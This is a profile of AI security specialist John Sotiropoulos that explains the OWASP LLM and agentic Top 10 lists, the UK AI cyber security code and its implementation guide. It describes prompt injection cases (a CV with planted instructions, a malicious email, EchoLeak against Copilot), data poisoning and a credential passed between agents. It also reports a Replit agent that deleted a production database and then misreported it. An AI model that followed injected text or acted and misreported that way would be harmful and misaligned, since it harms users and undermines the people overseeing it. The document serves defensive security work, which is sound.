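# John Sotiropoulos: career in software, AI security and OWASP

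## From software engineering to the first OWASP list for language models, up to August 2023

John Sotiropoulos is a UK-based AI security specialist. He founded the company Deep Cyber and holds several posts at the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's biography, *John Sotiropoulos*, he sits on that project's board and co-leads its Agentic Security Initiative, which writes guidance on AI agents. He also wrote the UK government's guide to its AI security code and a book on attacks against AI systems.

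Most of this work concerns software built on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. An LLM receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside material as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which is text that causes a model to follow their instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Version 1.1 of the *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (OWASP, 2023) gives the example of a job applicant who plants instructions in a CV so that when a recruiter asks an LLM to summarise it, the summary describes the applicant as an excellent candidate.

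Injected instructions can do more harm in AI agents, systems in which a model plans steps and acts through software tools with some independence from its user. An injected instruction can make an agent delete emails or buy goods, as well as distort its answers.

### Early career and Kainos

Little about Sotiropoulos's early career is public. The author biography on a bookseller's site, Alibris' *John Sotiropoulos*, lists him as a developer, chief technology officer, vice-president of engineering and chief architect, and then as a senior security architect at Kainos, responsible for AI security and for protecting national-scale systems in government, regulators and healthcare. By 2025 he was Kainos's head of AI security, and a speaker biography for an OWASP conference that year repeats the early roles in almost the same words. Speakers and authors usually supply such texts themselves, so the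 second biography is little independent confirmation of the first. Neither gives an employer before Kainos, a date, or a system he secured. The publisher's page for his book, *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies* (2024), credits him with a background in machine learning but gives no details.

He also does not appear to have published an account of when he joined Kainos or why he turned to AI. In *Knowing the unknowns* (2025), a Kainos podcast episode on AI security, he discussed the subject but not how he came to work on it. The earliest dated document that shows him at the company seems to be an August 2023 article, which he signed as senior security architect.

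Kainos is a UK-headquartered IT company listed on the London Stock Exchange. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes its customers as major public sector, commercial and healthcare organisations, which fits the work in Sotiropoulos's biographies. Its *Full Year Results 2026* (2026) reports revenue of £431.1 million for the year to March 2026.

A security architect at such a company designs a system's protection and advises the people who build it. For the equivalent job in the British government, Civil Service Careers' *Digital architecture* mentions assessing threats and risks and recommending ways to keep services safe. The Department for Education's *Architecture roles* adds judging the risk of proposed changes and developing secure approaches to new technologies.

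Threat modelling is one of the profession's standard techniques. Before a system goes into use, its designers list how someone could attack it and what would prevent each attack. Sotiropoulos recommended threat modelling several times in the Kainos podcast. He said business leaders should stop asking AI vendors whether a product is secure, because the answer will always be yes. Instead, they should work out how they intend to use the product, list the threats that follow from that use, and ask the vendor how it deals with each.

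### How volunteers made the 2023 list

OWASP's best-known publications are its lists of ten risks. Jeff Williams, one of its founders, wrote the first in 2001 for web developers, most of whom then knew little about building secure sites. The list for language models began with Steve Wilson, who worked at Contrast Security, where Williams was chief technology officer. Wilson recounts in a book chapter, O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, that in the spring of 2023 there was plenty of research on AI security but very little organised work on LLMs. Wilson collected papers and blog posts, summarised them with ChatGPT, gave it some entries from the web list, and asked for a draft in the same format. Wilson sent the result to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams was encouraging.

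Work on the list started in May 2023, according to IT Brew's *OWASP expands its LLM guidance beyond 'Top 10'*. Volunteers brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats, which they cut to ten in several rounds of voting. Sub-teams then revised each entry and opened it to public review. When draft 0.9 appeared, OWASP counted more than 440 members, of whom over 125 were active contributors. The final count was nearly 500 experts, of whom about 125, or roughly a quarter, were active. The credits include employees of Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and many security vendors.

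OWASP published the list on 1 August 2023. Sotiropoulos belonged to the core team, "providing expertise and governance", according to the article he wrote with Wilson that month. Wilson led the project, so his co-authorship makes this description better evidence than an author biography. The credits in version 1.1, dated October 2023, also name Sotiropoulos, with Kainos as his employer. They give only names and employers, so his share in any particular entry remains unknown.

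The ten risks of 2023 were these:

| Number | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Crafted text makes the model carry out an attacker's instructions |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Other software accepts the model's output unchecked, and may even run it as code |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Someone tampers with training data to plant biases or weaknesses |
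| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Costly requests slow the service or run up its bills |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside models, datasets or components bring in weaknesses |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals confidential data in its replies |
| LLM07 | Insecure plugin design | An add-on accepts unchecked input or lacks access control |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | The application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs |
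| LLM09 | Overreliance | People or systems trust faulty output without checking it |
| LLM10 | Model theft | Someone steals or copies a proprietary model |

### The August 2023 article with Wilson

The ranking does not show a company which risks apply to what it is building. Ten days after the list came out, Sotiropoulos and Wilson (2023) tried to fill this gap in *Safeguard your Gen AI journey with the OWASP Top 10*. They expected organisations to adopt generative AI in steps, from a simple application to elaborate automation, and they matched the risks to each step. The sequence was their own projection, and they gave no example of an organisation that had followed it. The piece appeared on Kainos's website and also promoted both men's employers. The sequence is still useful for sorting the list, because a team with a basic chatbot could leave about half of the entries for later.

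The starting point is a simple program that sends prompts to a public model, such as OpenAI's, and receives replies. The model probably runs in a sandbox, with limited access to the internet and other systems. This restricts what an attacker can gain from prompt injection, though the model may still produce harmful content or reveal sensitive data. Sotiropoulos and Wilson recommended using guardrails (programmable controls on exchanges with the model) and separating trusted from untrusted content.

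If another system uses the model's reply, it should validate it first, and free text is hard to validate. Their working rule was that any untrusted material in the prompt makes all of the output untrusted. They also wanted a person to review the output, especially when the model writes code that someone will run.

They also recommended human review to guard against overreliance, since models state falsehoods with authority and people tend to believe computers. The two men said models made these errors because they could not reason or check facts. That explanation no longer fits later models, but the errors persist, and misinformation was still on OWASP's list in 2026. The last concern at this step was the organisation's own data. A provider might train its model on customers' prompts and so expose them to other users, possibly in breach of data protection law. The remedy was to check that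 the provider's terms ruled this out.

In 2023 a plugin connected a model to an outside service, so that it could search the web, book a flight through Expedia or start a workflow in Zapier. The model called the plugin directly, so the application had little chance to check the plugin's inputs or outputs. Plugins also exposed the model to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a web page, file or email that the model reads while doing something else. Sotiropoulos and Wilson pointed to examples of attackers using this method to take over code repositories and extract emails. Security engineers call the fault a "confused deputy", meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

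The OWASP list illustrates excessive agency with an email assistant. A developer wants the assistant to summarise incoming mail, but picks a plugin that can also send it. A malicious email contains instructions that the model follows, and the user's mailbox begins to send spam. The developer could have prevented this by limiting the plugin's functionality (choosing one that only reads mail), its permissions (giving it a read-only login) or the assistant's autonomy (requiring the user to press "send" on every draft). Limiting the sending rate would not stop the attack but would reduce the damage.

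All of these remedies work even if the model follows the instructions in the malicious email. OWASP preferred them because it saw no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection within the model. It advised treating the model as an untrusted user and giving it minimal access. Sotiropoulos and Wilson also advised plugin developers to use input validation, authentication and authorisation, and to require explicit confirmation from the user before any sensitive operation. They suggested that buyers judge third-party plugins by the same criteria.

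**The organisation's own data.** Their example was a law firm that wants an application to find and cite statutes. A common technique for this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The firm stores its documents in a database as embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning, and the application finds the passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The largest risk is then to confidentiality, since an attacker may use prompt injection to extract data from the connected source. The main defence is access control on that source. The embedding tool and the database also come from outside suppliers, so the firm has to vet them.

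Some organisations host a model on their own infrastructure for privacy, and may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They gain control of the whole system but take on the risks of training. A ready-made model or dataset may already be poisoned, as researchers had demonstrated on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Poisoned material can also get into data the organisation gathers itself.

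Perhaps the article's most useful technical point is that fine-tuning also makes it harder to control who sees confidential information. With RAG, an application can restrict access to the source documents, but once a model has memorised a confidential fact in training, it is nearly impossible to control which users can extract it. An organisation that wants different staff to see different things therefore has a security reason to keep confidential material out of the training data.

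Private models are also a target for theft. Meta's LLaMA had leaked earlier that year, and an attacker can instead clone a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Sotiropoulos and Wilson wrote that Microsoft Research had replicated GPT-4 with a refinement of this method. In October, OWASP wrote more cautiously that an attacker who queries a model can extract only part of it, though training on synthetic data from the model could yield a "functional equivalent". The recommended defences were limits on the rate of requests and monitoring for suspicious patterns, perhaps with the help of a second LLM. Rate limits and caps on resources also protect against denial of service, in which an attacker's prompts use up the model's computing capacity.

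The final step was chained automation with software such as LangChain, a framework for linking models and outside systems into workflows, sometimes with several models in one chain. This part of the article is closest to today's AI agents. Most of the ten risks apply here, and each added layer of integration makes their effects worse. LangChain is also another outside component, and its developers had already had to fix vulnerabilities in it.

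Sotiropoulos and Wilson singled out the risks of excessive agency and overreliance. Someone automating a complicated process is strongly tempted to give the model broad powers and then stop checking its work. Sotiropoulos and Wilson advised granting the model only the access and functions the job requires, validating its outputs, and identifying the major decision points and putting a person at each.

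They proposed using the list as a source for threat modelling in all of these steps. The attack scenarios in each entry describe threats to look for, and the prevention sections describe possible countermeasures.

### Later editions

OpenAI has since retired plugins of that kind, and a newer list has replaced the 2023 one. The group behind the list widened its work and took the name OWASP GenAI Security Project. Its *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) dates the current edition to 3 August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, that edition ranks prompt injection first, sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Supply chain risks and the poisoning of data or models come next. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption, misinformation, the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and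 finally improper output handling. Plugin design and model theft no longer have their own entries.

Excessive agency rose from eighth place in 2023 to sixth in the 2025 edition and third in 2026. The 2026 ranking also has a firmer basis than the 2023 votes. It was the first to use recorded incidents, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026). The 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the result, and practitioner consensus for the other three quarters.

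## Standards work, a book and the UK government's guide, 2023 to 2025

Sotiropoulos's next article, *Navigating the present to safeguard the future* (Haber, Sotiropoulos and Brink, 2023), was for governments as well as companies. It came out on 1 November 2023, the day the British government opened the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. His co-authors were David Haber, founder and chief executive of the AI security company Lakera, and Suzanne Brink, data ethics manager at Kainos. The summit was to focus on the misuse of advanced AI and the risk that people lose control of it. The three thought it sensible to give priority to misuse and security. But they wrote that policy takes time, and that almost every major organisation was hoping to put generative AI into production within months. They proposed six measures that could start at once.

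Haber and colleagues wanted companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others base their products, to test them before release. This testing would include red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. Haber and colleagues wanted the same requirement for open-source models, and they wanted companies that adapt or deploy a model to test their own applications. They also called for builders to adopt open standards they can act on, such as OWASP's 2023 list, and for standards bodies to align their standards with each other. They urged companies to invest in automated defences, because a standard is of little use if it is hard to implement, and to build security and data ethics together into a project from its first threat model and risk assessment.

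The case for ethics rested partly on an analysis of 106 AI incidents between 2011 and 2022. Half concerned privacy, 31% bias and 14% explainability. A secure system can still produce discriminatory results. The figures don't measure how serious each incident was, and nearly all the incidents predate the LLM products that companies were about to deploy. Haber and colleagues expected the proportions to change as AI became more general.

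Three of the six measures include an example from an author's own organisation: OWASP for open standards, Lakera for automated defences and Kainos for secure-by-design delivery. Lakera sells the kind of defence the article recommends. Haber and colleagues gave no test results for Lakera's tools, and elsewhere mentioned open questions about the theoretical limits of guardrails. The advice on testing and common standards does not depend on any of these products.

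They presented the measures as immediate safeguards and wanted the debate on longer-term risks to continue as well. Testing before release is probably the measure most directly relevant to loss of control, which the summit was to discuss. The other measures mainly protect the applications that companies build on top of a model.

### Aligning the standards

The article's byline gives Sotiropoulos a second OWASP role, "Standards Alignment Lead". Several organisations were cataloguing attacks on AI at the same time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. OWASP has the list for LLMs, another for machine learning, and the AI Exchange, a wider collection of threats and controls.

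If two catalogues use different names for an attack, or different boundaries between attacks, a security team cannot easily tell whether a tool built for one catalogue also covers the other, and vulnerability reports become hard to compare. Haber and colleagues feared that this would confuse the people who build and defend AI systems. They wrote that OWASP, NIST, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, were already discussing how to align their work.

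A 2025 conference biography from OWASP credits Sotiropoulos with leading this alignment. Besides those three organisations, it names the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that NIST brought together to work on AI safety. He was OWASP's lead in the consortium. The biographies differ on his role in the AI Exchange, with Alibris listing him as a core member and Help Net Security, a cyber security news site, as a co-lead. None of them describes what he did in the consortium. His later guide for the UK government is better evidence of alignment work, because in it he matched individual security controls to publications from most of these bodies.

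### The book on adversarial AI

In July 2024 the technical publisher Packt published Sotiropoulos's 602-page book *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*. Adversarial AI here means attacks that exploit how AI systems learn and work. The book is intended for security staff and developers, preferably with some knowledge of Python. In the preface, available on O'Reilly's site, Sotiropoulos wrote that he would act as an attacker, stage attacks to demonstrate the threats, and then discuss how to counter them.

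Readers therefore begin by building something to attack. In the chapter "Building Our Adversarial Playground", according to a summary at the bookseller Schweitzer Online, they set up a test environment, create some basic models and build a sample image recognition service. They then secure the service with ordinary measures, such as scanning its code for vulnerabilities. According to O'Reilly's *Part 1*, the book's opening part also includes the first adversarial attack on the service, presumably to show that ordinary measures are not enough.

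The next part covers attacks on a model during its development, such as poisoning its data, inserting backdoors or tampering with its code. Attacks on deployed systems come next, followed by generative AI, including deepfakes, prompt injection and the poisoning of LLMs. The last part covers secure design, threat modelling and "MLSecOps", which means making security a routine part of developing and running machine learning models. Six of the 19 chapters are about generative AI, going by the contents in Packt's *Share your thoughts*, so the book covers much more than the language models of OWASP's 2023 list.

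Help Net Security's reviewer found the book most useful on defence. For each class of attack, Sotiropoulos sets out countermeasures, including anomaly detection, records of where a model came from, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs so it learns to withstand them. The reviewer called the book "a serious reference" and thought the early chapters would help heads of security evaluate vendors' claims. The review contains no criticism, and the reviewer did not mention trying the exercises.

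The OWASP GenAI Security Project calls Sotiropoulos a "bestselling author", the conference biography calls the book "bestselling", and Kainos has written of its "best-selling material on adversarial AI". None of the three gives a sales figure or names a bestseller list. The publisher's page for the book shows an average rating of 4.9 from 13 ratings, too few to tell much about sales.

### The UK code and the commission to explain it

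In 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed a voluntary code of practice on AI security and asked for comments. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a slide presentation, records 12 workshops and 123 responses. Of the respondents, 80% supported the department's approach and 11% opposed it. Their main request was for more guidance on putting the code into practice. DSIT commissioned Sotiropoulos to write this guidance, and published his Implementation Guide with the final code on 31 January 2025.

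Accounts from that day differ on his title and on who received the commission. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page for the two documents, calls him "Senior Security Architect at Kainos" and names him as the person commissioned. Kainos (2025) announced that DSIT had commissioned the company and that Sotiropoulos, its "Head of AI Security", had led the project. OWASP (2025) also called him Head of AI Security. Perhaps he changed jobs while he was writing and the government kept the old title, but neither DSIT nor Kainos explained the difference.

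Kainos's description does not rule out contributions from colleagues. Sotiropoulos seems to have drafted at least much of the guide himself, since several links in the government's PDF still point to a folder in his Kainos account. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version, and the NCSC's slides also list the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, as a reviewer.

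DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, which follow a system from design to disposal:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
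| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and other affected people |
| Maintenance | 11. Keep up security updates; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Each principle has several provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, although the code as a whole is voluntary. The government added the principle on disposal after the consultation.

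For each provision, Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, described the related threat, gave example controls and listed further reading. He applied the controls to four scenarios:

- **Chatbot:** an organisation builds a chatbot on another company's LLM, for its staff and customers.
- **Fraud detection:** a mid-size software company takes an open-access model and trains it further to find fraudulent payments.
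- **LLM platform:** a technology company develops a model that handles text, audio and images, and sells access to it.
- **Open-access LLM:** a small organisation develops a specialised model, for example for legal work or for advice to farmers.

The scenarios show how the same threat can matter more in one setting than in another. Sotiropoulos rated indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment, where an applicant could plant instructions in a CV, but as a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The method is uneven, though, because for many provisions the entry for one scenario only refers the reader to another.

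### Human oversight in two of the scenarios

The guide is most specific in Principle 4, on human responsibility. In 2023 Sotiropoulos and Wilson advised companies to put a person at each major decision point. The guide adds a way to choose what that person should be able to do.

If the chatbot gains the ability to book appointments and order office supplies, a mistake would do low to moderate harm, so Sotiropoulos gives staff an override to cancel a booking or order afterwards. If it also starts offering customers personalised packages, the legal and reputational risks are high, so an employee must review and approve each package before it goes out.

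In the fraud detection scenario, the reviewer has difficulty understanding why the model flagged a payment. Sotiropoulos recommends the explanation techniques SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates how much each feature of a payment contributed to its score, and LIME fits a simpler model that approximates the original model around a single decision. A dashboard lists the riskiest flagged payments first and shows the reasons beside each one. Data protection law is another reason for this design, because Article 22 of the UK GDPR restricts significant decisions about people based solely on automated processing.

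Because a reviewer may still approve whatever the machine suggests, the guide includes tests of the reviewers. In a hiring version of the chatbot, the organisation regularly samples candidates the AI marked as unsuitable and checks whether staff were right to confirm or overrule it. The fraud team tests whether its reviewers can tell real fraud from false alarms. Sotiropoulos also wanted interfaces that do not train people to click "approve".

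He suggests giving reviewers a summary of a chatbot's reasoning when it makes triage decisions. But a language model's explanation of an answer may not match the process that produced it, so reviewers would also need to check the user's original messages.

Oversight also includes telling people what they may not do with a system. Chatbot users are warned not to upload classified documents. In the fraud case, threat modelling shows that an employee could use the system to track someone's spending without consent, so the company prohibits this, trains staff and monitors for unusual access.

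Even with human review, developers still need to limit what a system can do. Under Principle 2, the guide warns that attackers may coerce AI agents and calls for "extreme care" over the accounts given to them. Sotiropoulos advised developers to consider what would happen if the chatbot used its connections to other systems in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. They could also list every connection and permission and ask a security specialist what harm these could do. He wanted the assessment to cover "all possible model states". No one can do that literally for a large language model, but developers can limit its permissions without predicting everything it might do.

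### How outsiders received the guide

Ten days later, the law firm Mishcon de Reya published *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025), which it produced using its own experts and an in-house AI tool. The review calls the guide "a very positive step" and praises its attention to bias, copyright and other matters that security guidance often leaves out. The firm also warns that, in its experience, an organisation can comply fully with a standard and still have poor security. Compliance can make security worse if it becomes a goal in itself, especially when compliance and security share a budget.

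Mishcon de Reya also expected small or inexperienced organisations, especially start-ups, to find the controls difficult. Sotiropoulos had made some allowance for them: the small organisation in his examples skips the formal governance framework, records its risk assessments on a wiki page and uses free diagram tools for threat modelling. But it must still consider the same threats as the large LLM provider, and its few employees have to learn about data protection, poisoning and prompt injection on their own, so the firm's objection is still reasonable. The firm reviewed the document when it was new, before anyone could have measured whether the controls worked. It expected the example controls to need expansion once organisations had used them, and saw a need for more practical resources, training and real-world examples.

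OWASP responded more warmly, with Scott Clinton, the other co-lead of its generative AI project, calling the guide's use of OWASP material "a fantastic validation" of the project's strategy. Since Sotiropoulos co-led that project, his decision to cite it is weak evidence of outside approval. The government's own citations are stronger evidence. DSIT lists OWASP among the references for at least the first nine principles of the code.

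### From UK guidance to ETSI documents

DSIT planned from the start to submit both documents to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), as the basis for an international standard and a companion guide. Sotiropoulos's biography from the OWASP GenAI Security Project describes his guide as "now the ETSI EN 304 223 standard". This is wrong, because that standard grew out of the code:

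| UK document | What it became at ETSI |
|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Technical Specification TS 104 223 (April 2025), then European Standard EN 304 223 (December 2025) |
| Implementation Guide | Technical Report TR 104 128 (May 2025) |

ETSI (2025) announced the Technical Specification, which divides the 13 principles into 72 more detailed ones, on 23 April 2025 and promised a separate implementation guide. It published that guide in May as the *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which keeps Sotiropoulos's four scenarios and much of his wording. The foreword credits ETSI's committee on securing AI, on which he sits according to his OWASP biography. The committee added an annex that compares the code with ETSI's existing work. Some of the committee's comments are unenthusiastic. For example, it notes that balancing security against performance is a principle for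 all systems, not just AI.

The specification then went to national standards bodies in more than 30 European countries for comment. ETSI adopted the result on 8 December 2025 as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and announced it the following month. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) confirms that EN 304 223 began as TS 104 223 and describes TR 104 128 as the guide published alongside it.

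EN 304 223 contains the requirements for compliance. It cites TR 104 128 for examples, but lists the report among references that are not necessary for conformance. The 2025 conference biography was more accurate than the later one because it said only that the code and guide had gone to ETSI for standardisation. Sotiropoulos can fairly claim to have written the original of an ETSI Technical Report that accompanies the standard.

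The guide suggests that companies buying AI services ask suppliers for evidence that they follow the code. But a supplier can meet every provision without knowing how a particular customer intends to use its product. The customer still has to do threat modelling, as Sotiropoulos urged business leaders to do in the Kainos podcast of June 2025, a month after the ETSI report came out.

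## Leading OWASP's work on AI agents and leaving Kainos, 2024 to 2026

By the time of that podcast, Sotiropoulos was also co-leading an OWASP group on AI agents. OWASP (2024) announced the Agentic Security Initiative (ASI) on 15 December 2024, about seven weeks before the British government published his guide.

OWASP already called part of the problem "excessive agency", and the usual remedy was to remove any powers an application did not need. That works for an assistant that only summarises email, but it helps less with an agent that needs wide powers to do its job.

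The founders saw further complications. An agent that revises its own plans may find a way around a safeguard. Its long-term memory gives attackers something new to corrupt, and because it can run code or call outside services, it can carry out a bad plan. Once several agents talk to each other, people can no longer check every step, which weakens the human approval that OWASP had recommended since 2023.

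The first ASI document, a catalogue of threats to agents and ways to reduce them, came out in February 2025. The group then published a guide to threat modelling, a guide for developers, a report on governance and a regularly updated survey of security products. It also built FinBot, a practice application where people can safely try out attacks and defences. Shorter papers cover agents' identities and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

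Sotiropoulos co-leads the ASI with Ron F. Del Rosario, who heads AI security for a business unit of the software company SAP. Sotiropoulos chaired the group's best-known product, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, and Keren Katz, then at the security company Tenable, co-led it. The core team had nine members in January 2026. As with the 2023 list, it is not known how much he contributed to any particular entry.

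An expert review board also checks the drafts. Its 11 members include Apostol Vassilev of NIST, Vasilios Mavroudis and Josh Collier of the Alan Turing Institute, and staff from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle and Cisco. The press release for the list also mentions the European Commission, though none of the 11 is listed with that affiliation. The board is only partly independent, because some members work for companies that sell agents or tools to secure them, and one co-leads another OWASP project.

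### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) dates the list to 9 December 2025. The team released it the next day at a summit in London. About 400 people attended, according to OWASP's *GenAI Security Agentic Security Summit, Europe*. The list had more than 100 contributors according to the press release, and hundreds according to the launch post.

The ten risks fall into groups according to what fails:

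| What fails | Entries | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the user's aim with an attacker's |
| Tools and permissions | ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation; ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully, or acts with authority it should not have |
| Components and code | ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities; ASI05 Unexpected code execution | An outside tool or model is malicious, or the agent runs unsafe code |
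| Memory | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False information that an attacker stores influences later tasks |
| Communication between agents | ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication; ASI08 Cascading failures | Someone forges or alters messages, or one agent's error spreads to others |
| Human trust | ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful |
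| The agent itself | ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts against its owner |

ASI01 (goal hijack) and ASI02 (tool misuse) are the hardest categories to tell apart. In a goal hijack, the user asks for one thing and the agent does another. Sotiropoulos's example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which hidden instructions in an email could make it disclose earlier messages when the user asked for a summary. In tool misuse, the agent may still be carrying out the user's request. For example, an agent told to delete old records can delete current ones because an attacker has misled it about which are old.

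Some of the risks can arise without an attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example of a cascading failure, an agent that monitors a network mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack. Other defensive agents act on the false alarm and start shutting systems down, which causes an outage.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote in their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that "these are not theoretical risks". They named a case for six of the ten risks. For ASI10, they cited the coding platform Replit, where an agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. They named no case for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, and Sotiropoulos's later examples of these four seem hypothetical. They therefore offered the least public evidence for failures between agents.

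CSO Online's *Managing agentic AI risk* (2025) judged the list immediately useful to heads of security but said it needed more detail on countermeasures and the likelihood of each attack. Likelihood matters to a company that cannot deal with all ten risks at once.

### How an agent inherits a credential

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of January 2026 slides hosted on NIST's website, includes an example of ASI03. A coding assistant holds a token, or digital key, that lets it change the settings of a company's GitHub repositories. It hands part of a job to a second agent, a task coordinator that should have few powers, and the token is passed along by mistake. An attacker who can send the coordinator a request may then get it to delete a private repository or make it public. The coordinator has become a confused deputy, like the plugins of 2023, except that nobody decided to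 give it this authority.

Several of the defences Sotiropoulos listed for agents in general would interrupt this sequence. Isolating each agent's memory and context could keep the token from reaching the coordinator. If it got there anyway, restricting the token to one workflow would limit the damage, unless both agents belonged to that workflow. The company would then need continuous authorisation, which checks at every action whether the requesting agent is entitled to take it. The coordinator has no right to change repository settings, so its request would fail.

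Strict limits on tools would also stop the attack if they left the coordinator unable to change a repository. The company could require a person to approve each deletion. Monitoring might reveal that the coordinator had started using GitHub, but possibly only after the repository was deleted. Signed messages between agents, another recommended defence, would not help much here because both agents are genuine.

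Most of these controls depend on other systems being able to tell one agent from another. Sotiropoulos called the available models of identity and trust "emerging but immature". Agent registries, for example, had strong support in standards but weak implementations.

### His advice on defending agents

EchoLeak shows why Sotiropoulos wanted more than conventional access control. Copilot leaked the data using the victim's own permissions, so checking only those permissions would not have stopped it. He wrote that "zero trust", the principle of verifying every request even if it comes from inside the network, still matters but is not enough alone. He would add checks on the content an agent reads, permissions designed for agents, monitoring of their use, and separation of duties, so that no single agent controls a whole sensitive process.

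He gave particular attention to agents' memory. Developers increasingly adapt an agent by adding to what it remembers instead of training its model further. This moves the risks of fine-tuning from a controlled training process into a system already in use. He recommends validating information before an agent stores it, and isolating and encrypting the store.

For detection, he recommended detailed logs, regular red teaming and alerts when an agent uses an unexpected tool or contacts a new partner. Rate limits and separating agents into groups would contain a failure that these measures missed.

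A company does not need every control for every agent, and Sotiropoulos proposed an "exposure spectrum" to help it choose:

| Type of deployment | Rating | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Contained agent from a vendor, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot | Low | Manipulation and data leaks |
| Vendor's agent with access to enterprise data, such as Salesforce Einstein | Low to medium | Exposure of data for which vendor and customer share responsibility |
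| AI coding tools, such as Cursor or Replit | Low to medium | Local privileges with limited isolation |
| Agent that staff build with low-code tools | Medium to high | Excess privileges and code execution |
| Single agent that a company develops itself | Medium to high | Need for the company's own governance and sandboxing |
| Agent that uses third-party tools | High | Supply chain attacks and impersonation |
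| Several agents within one organisation | High | Cascading failures and altered messages |
| Agents spread across organisations | Critical | Compromise of the whole network |

His own examples show that a buyer would be wrong to take a low rating to mean a tool is safe. Copilot has the lowest rating, but his example of data theft without a click from the victim involved Copilot. He rated coding tools low to medium, though one of them deleted a production database. The mismatch is probably because he was rating "risk complexity", so the scale reflects how many parts can fail and interact more than how much harm a failure would do.

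Other guidance fills some of this gap. In May 2026 cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) advised organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, according to the summary in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026). Sotiropoulos's spectrum starts instead with the design of the system. In June OWASP introduced a grid that compares six levels of agent deployment with four levels of organisational maturity, according to the trade show Infosecurity Europe (2026). The grid shows where a company's governance lags behind its use of agents.

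Sotiropoulos headed his slide on deceptive behaviour in agents "not a Terminator Movie". He attributed the behaviour to over-optimisation and cited an OpenAI paper on hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with confidence. In his summary, an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucinations worse. Training that rewards a model for answering can lead it to invent an answer.

In the launch post they had signed a month earlier, Sotiropoulos and his colleagues sounded more alarmed, calling rogue agents "far more unsettling" than the other risks and writing of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The two accounts are compatible, since over-optimisation could cause concealment. But research on hallucinations mainly explains why a model makes things up, and does not by itself explain why an agent would take a destructive action and then misreport it. Either way,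 Sotiropoulos advised defenders to treat unusual agent behaviour as they would an insider threat.

### Who uses the list

Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* matches the risks on the list to controls in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents, and Agent 365, its product for managing them. For example, an attacker might try to persuade a customer-support agent to add a function that sends logs to an outside address. The agent cannot add it by itself, because someone must republish the agent to change its logic.

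The account is good evidence that Microsoft finds the list useful for explaining its security features, but it is marketing and contains no test results. Two members of Microsoft's AI red team also sat on the review board. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has less at stake commercially, and its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* links six of the ten entries to the FINOS AI governance framework. The list also seems to be in use at AWS, since the programme for an OWASP summit in June 2026 included a talk on implementing it there.

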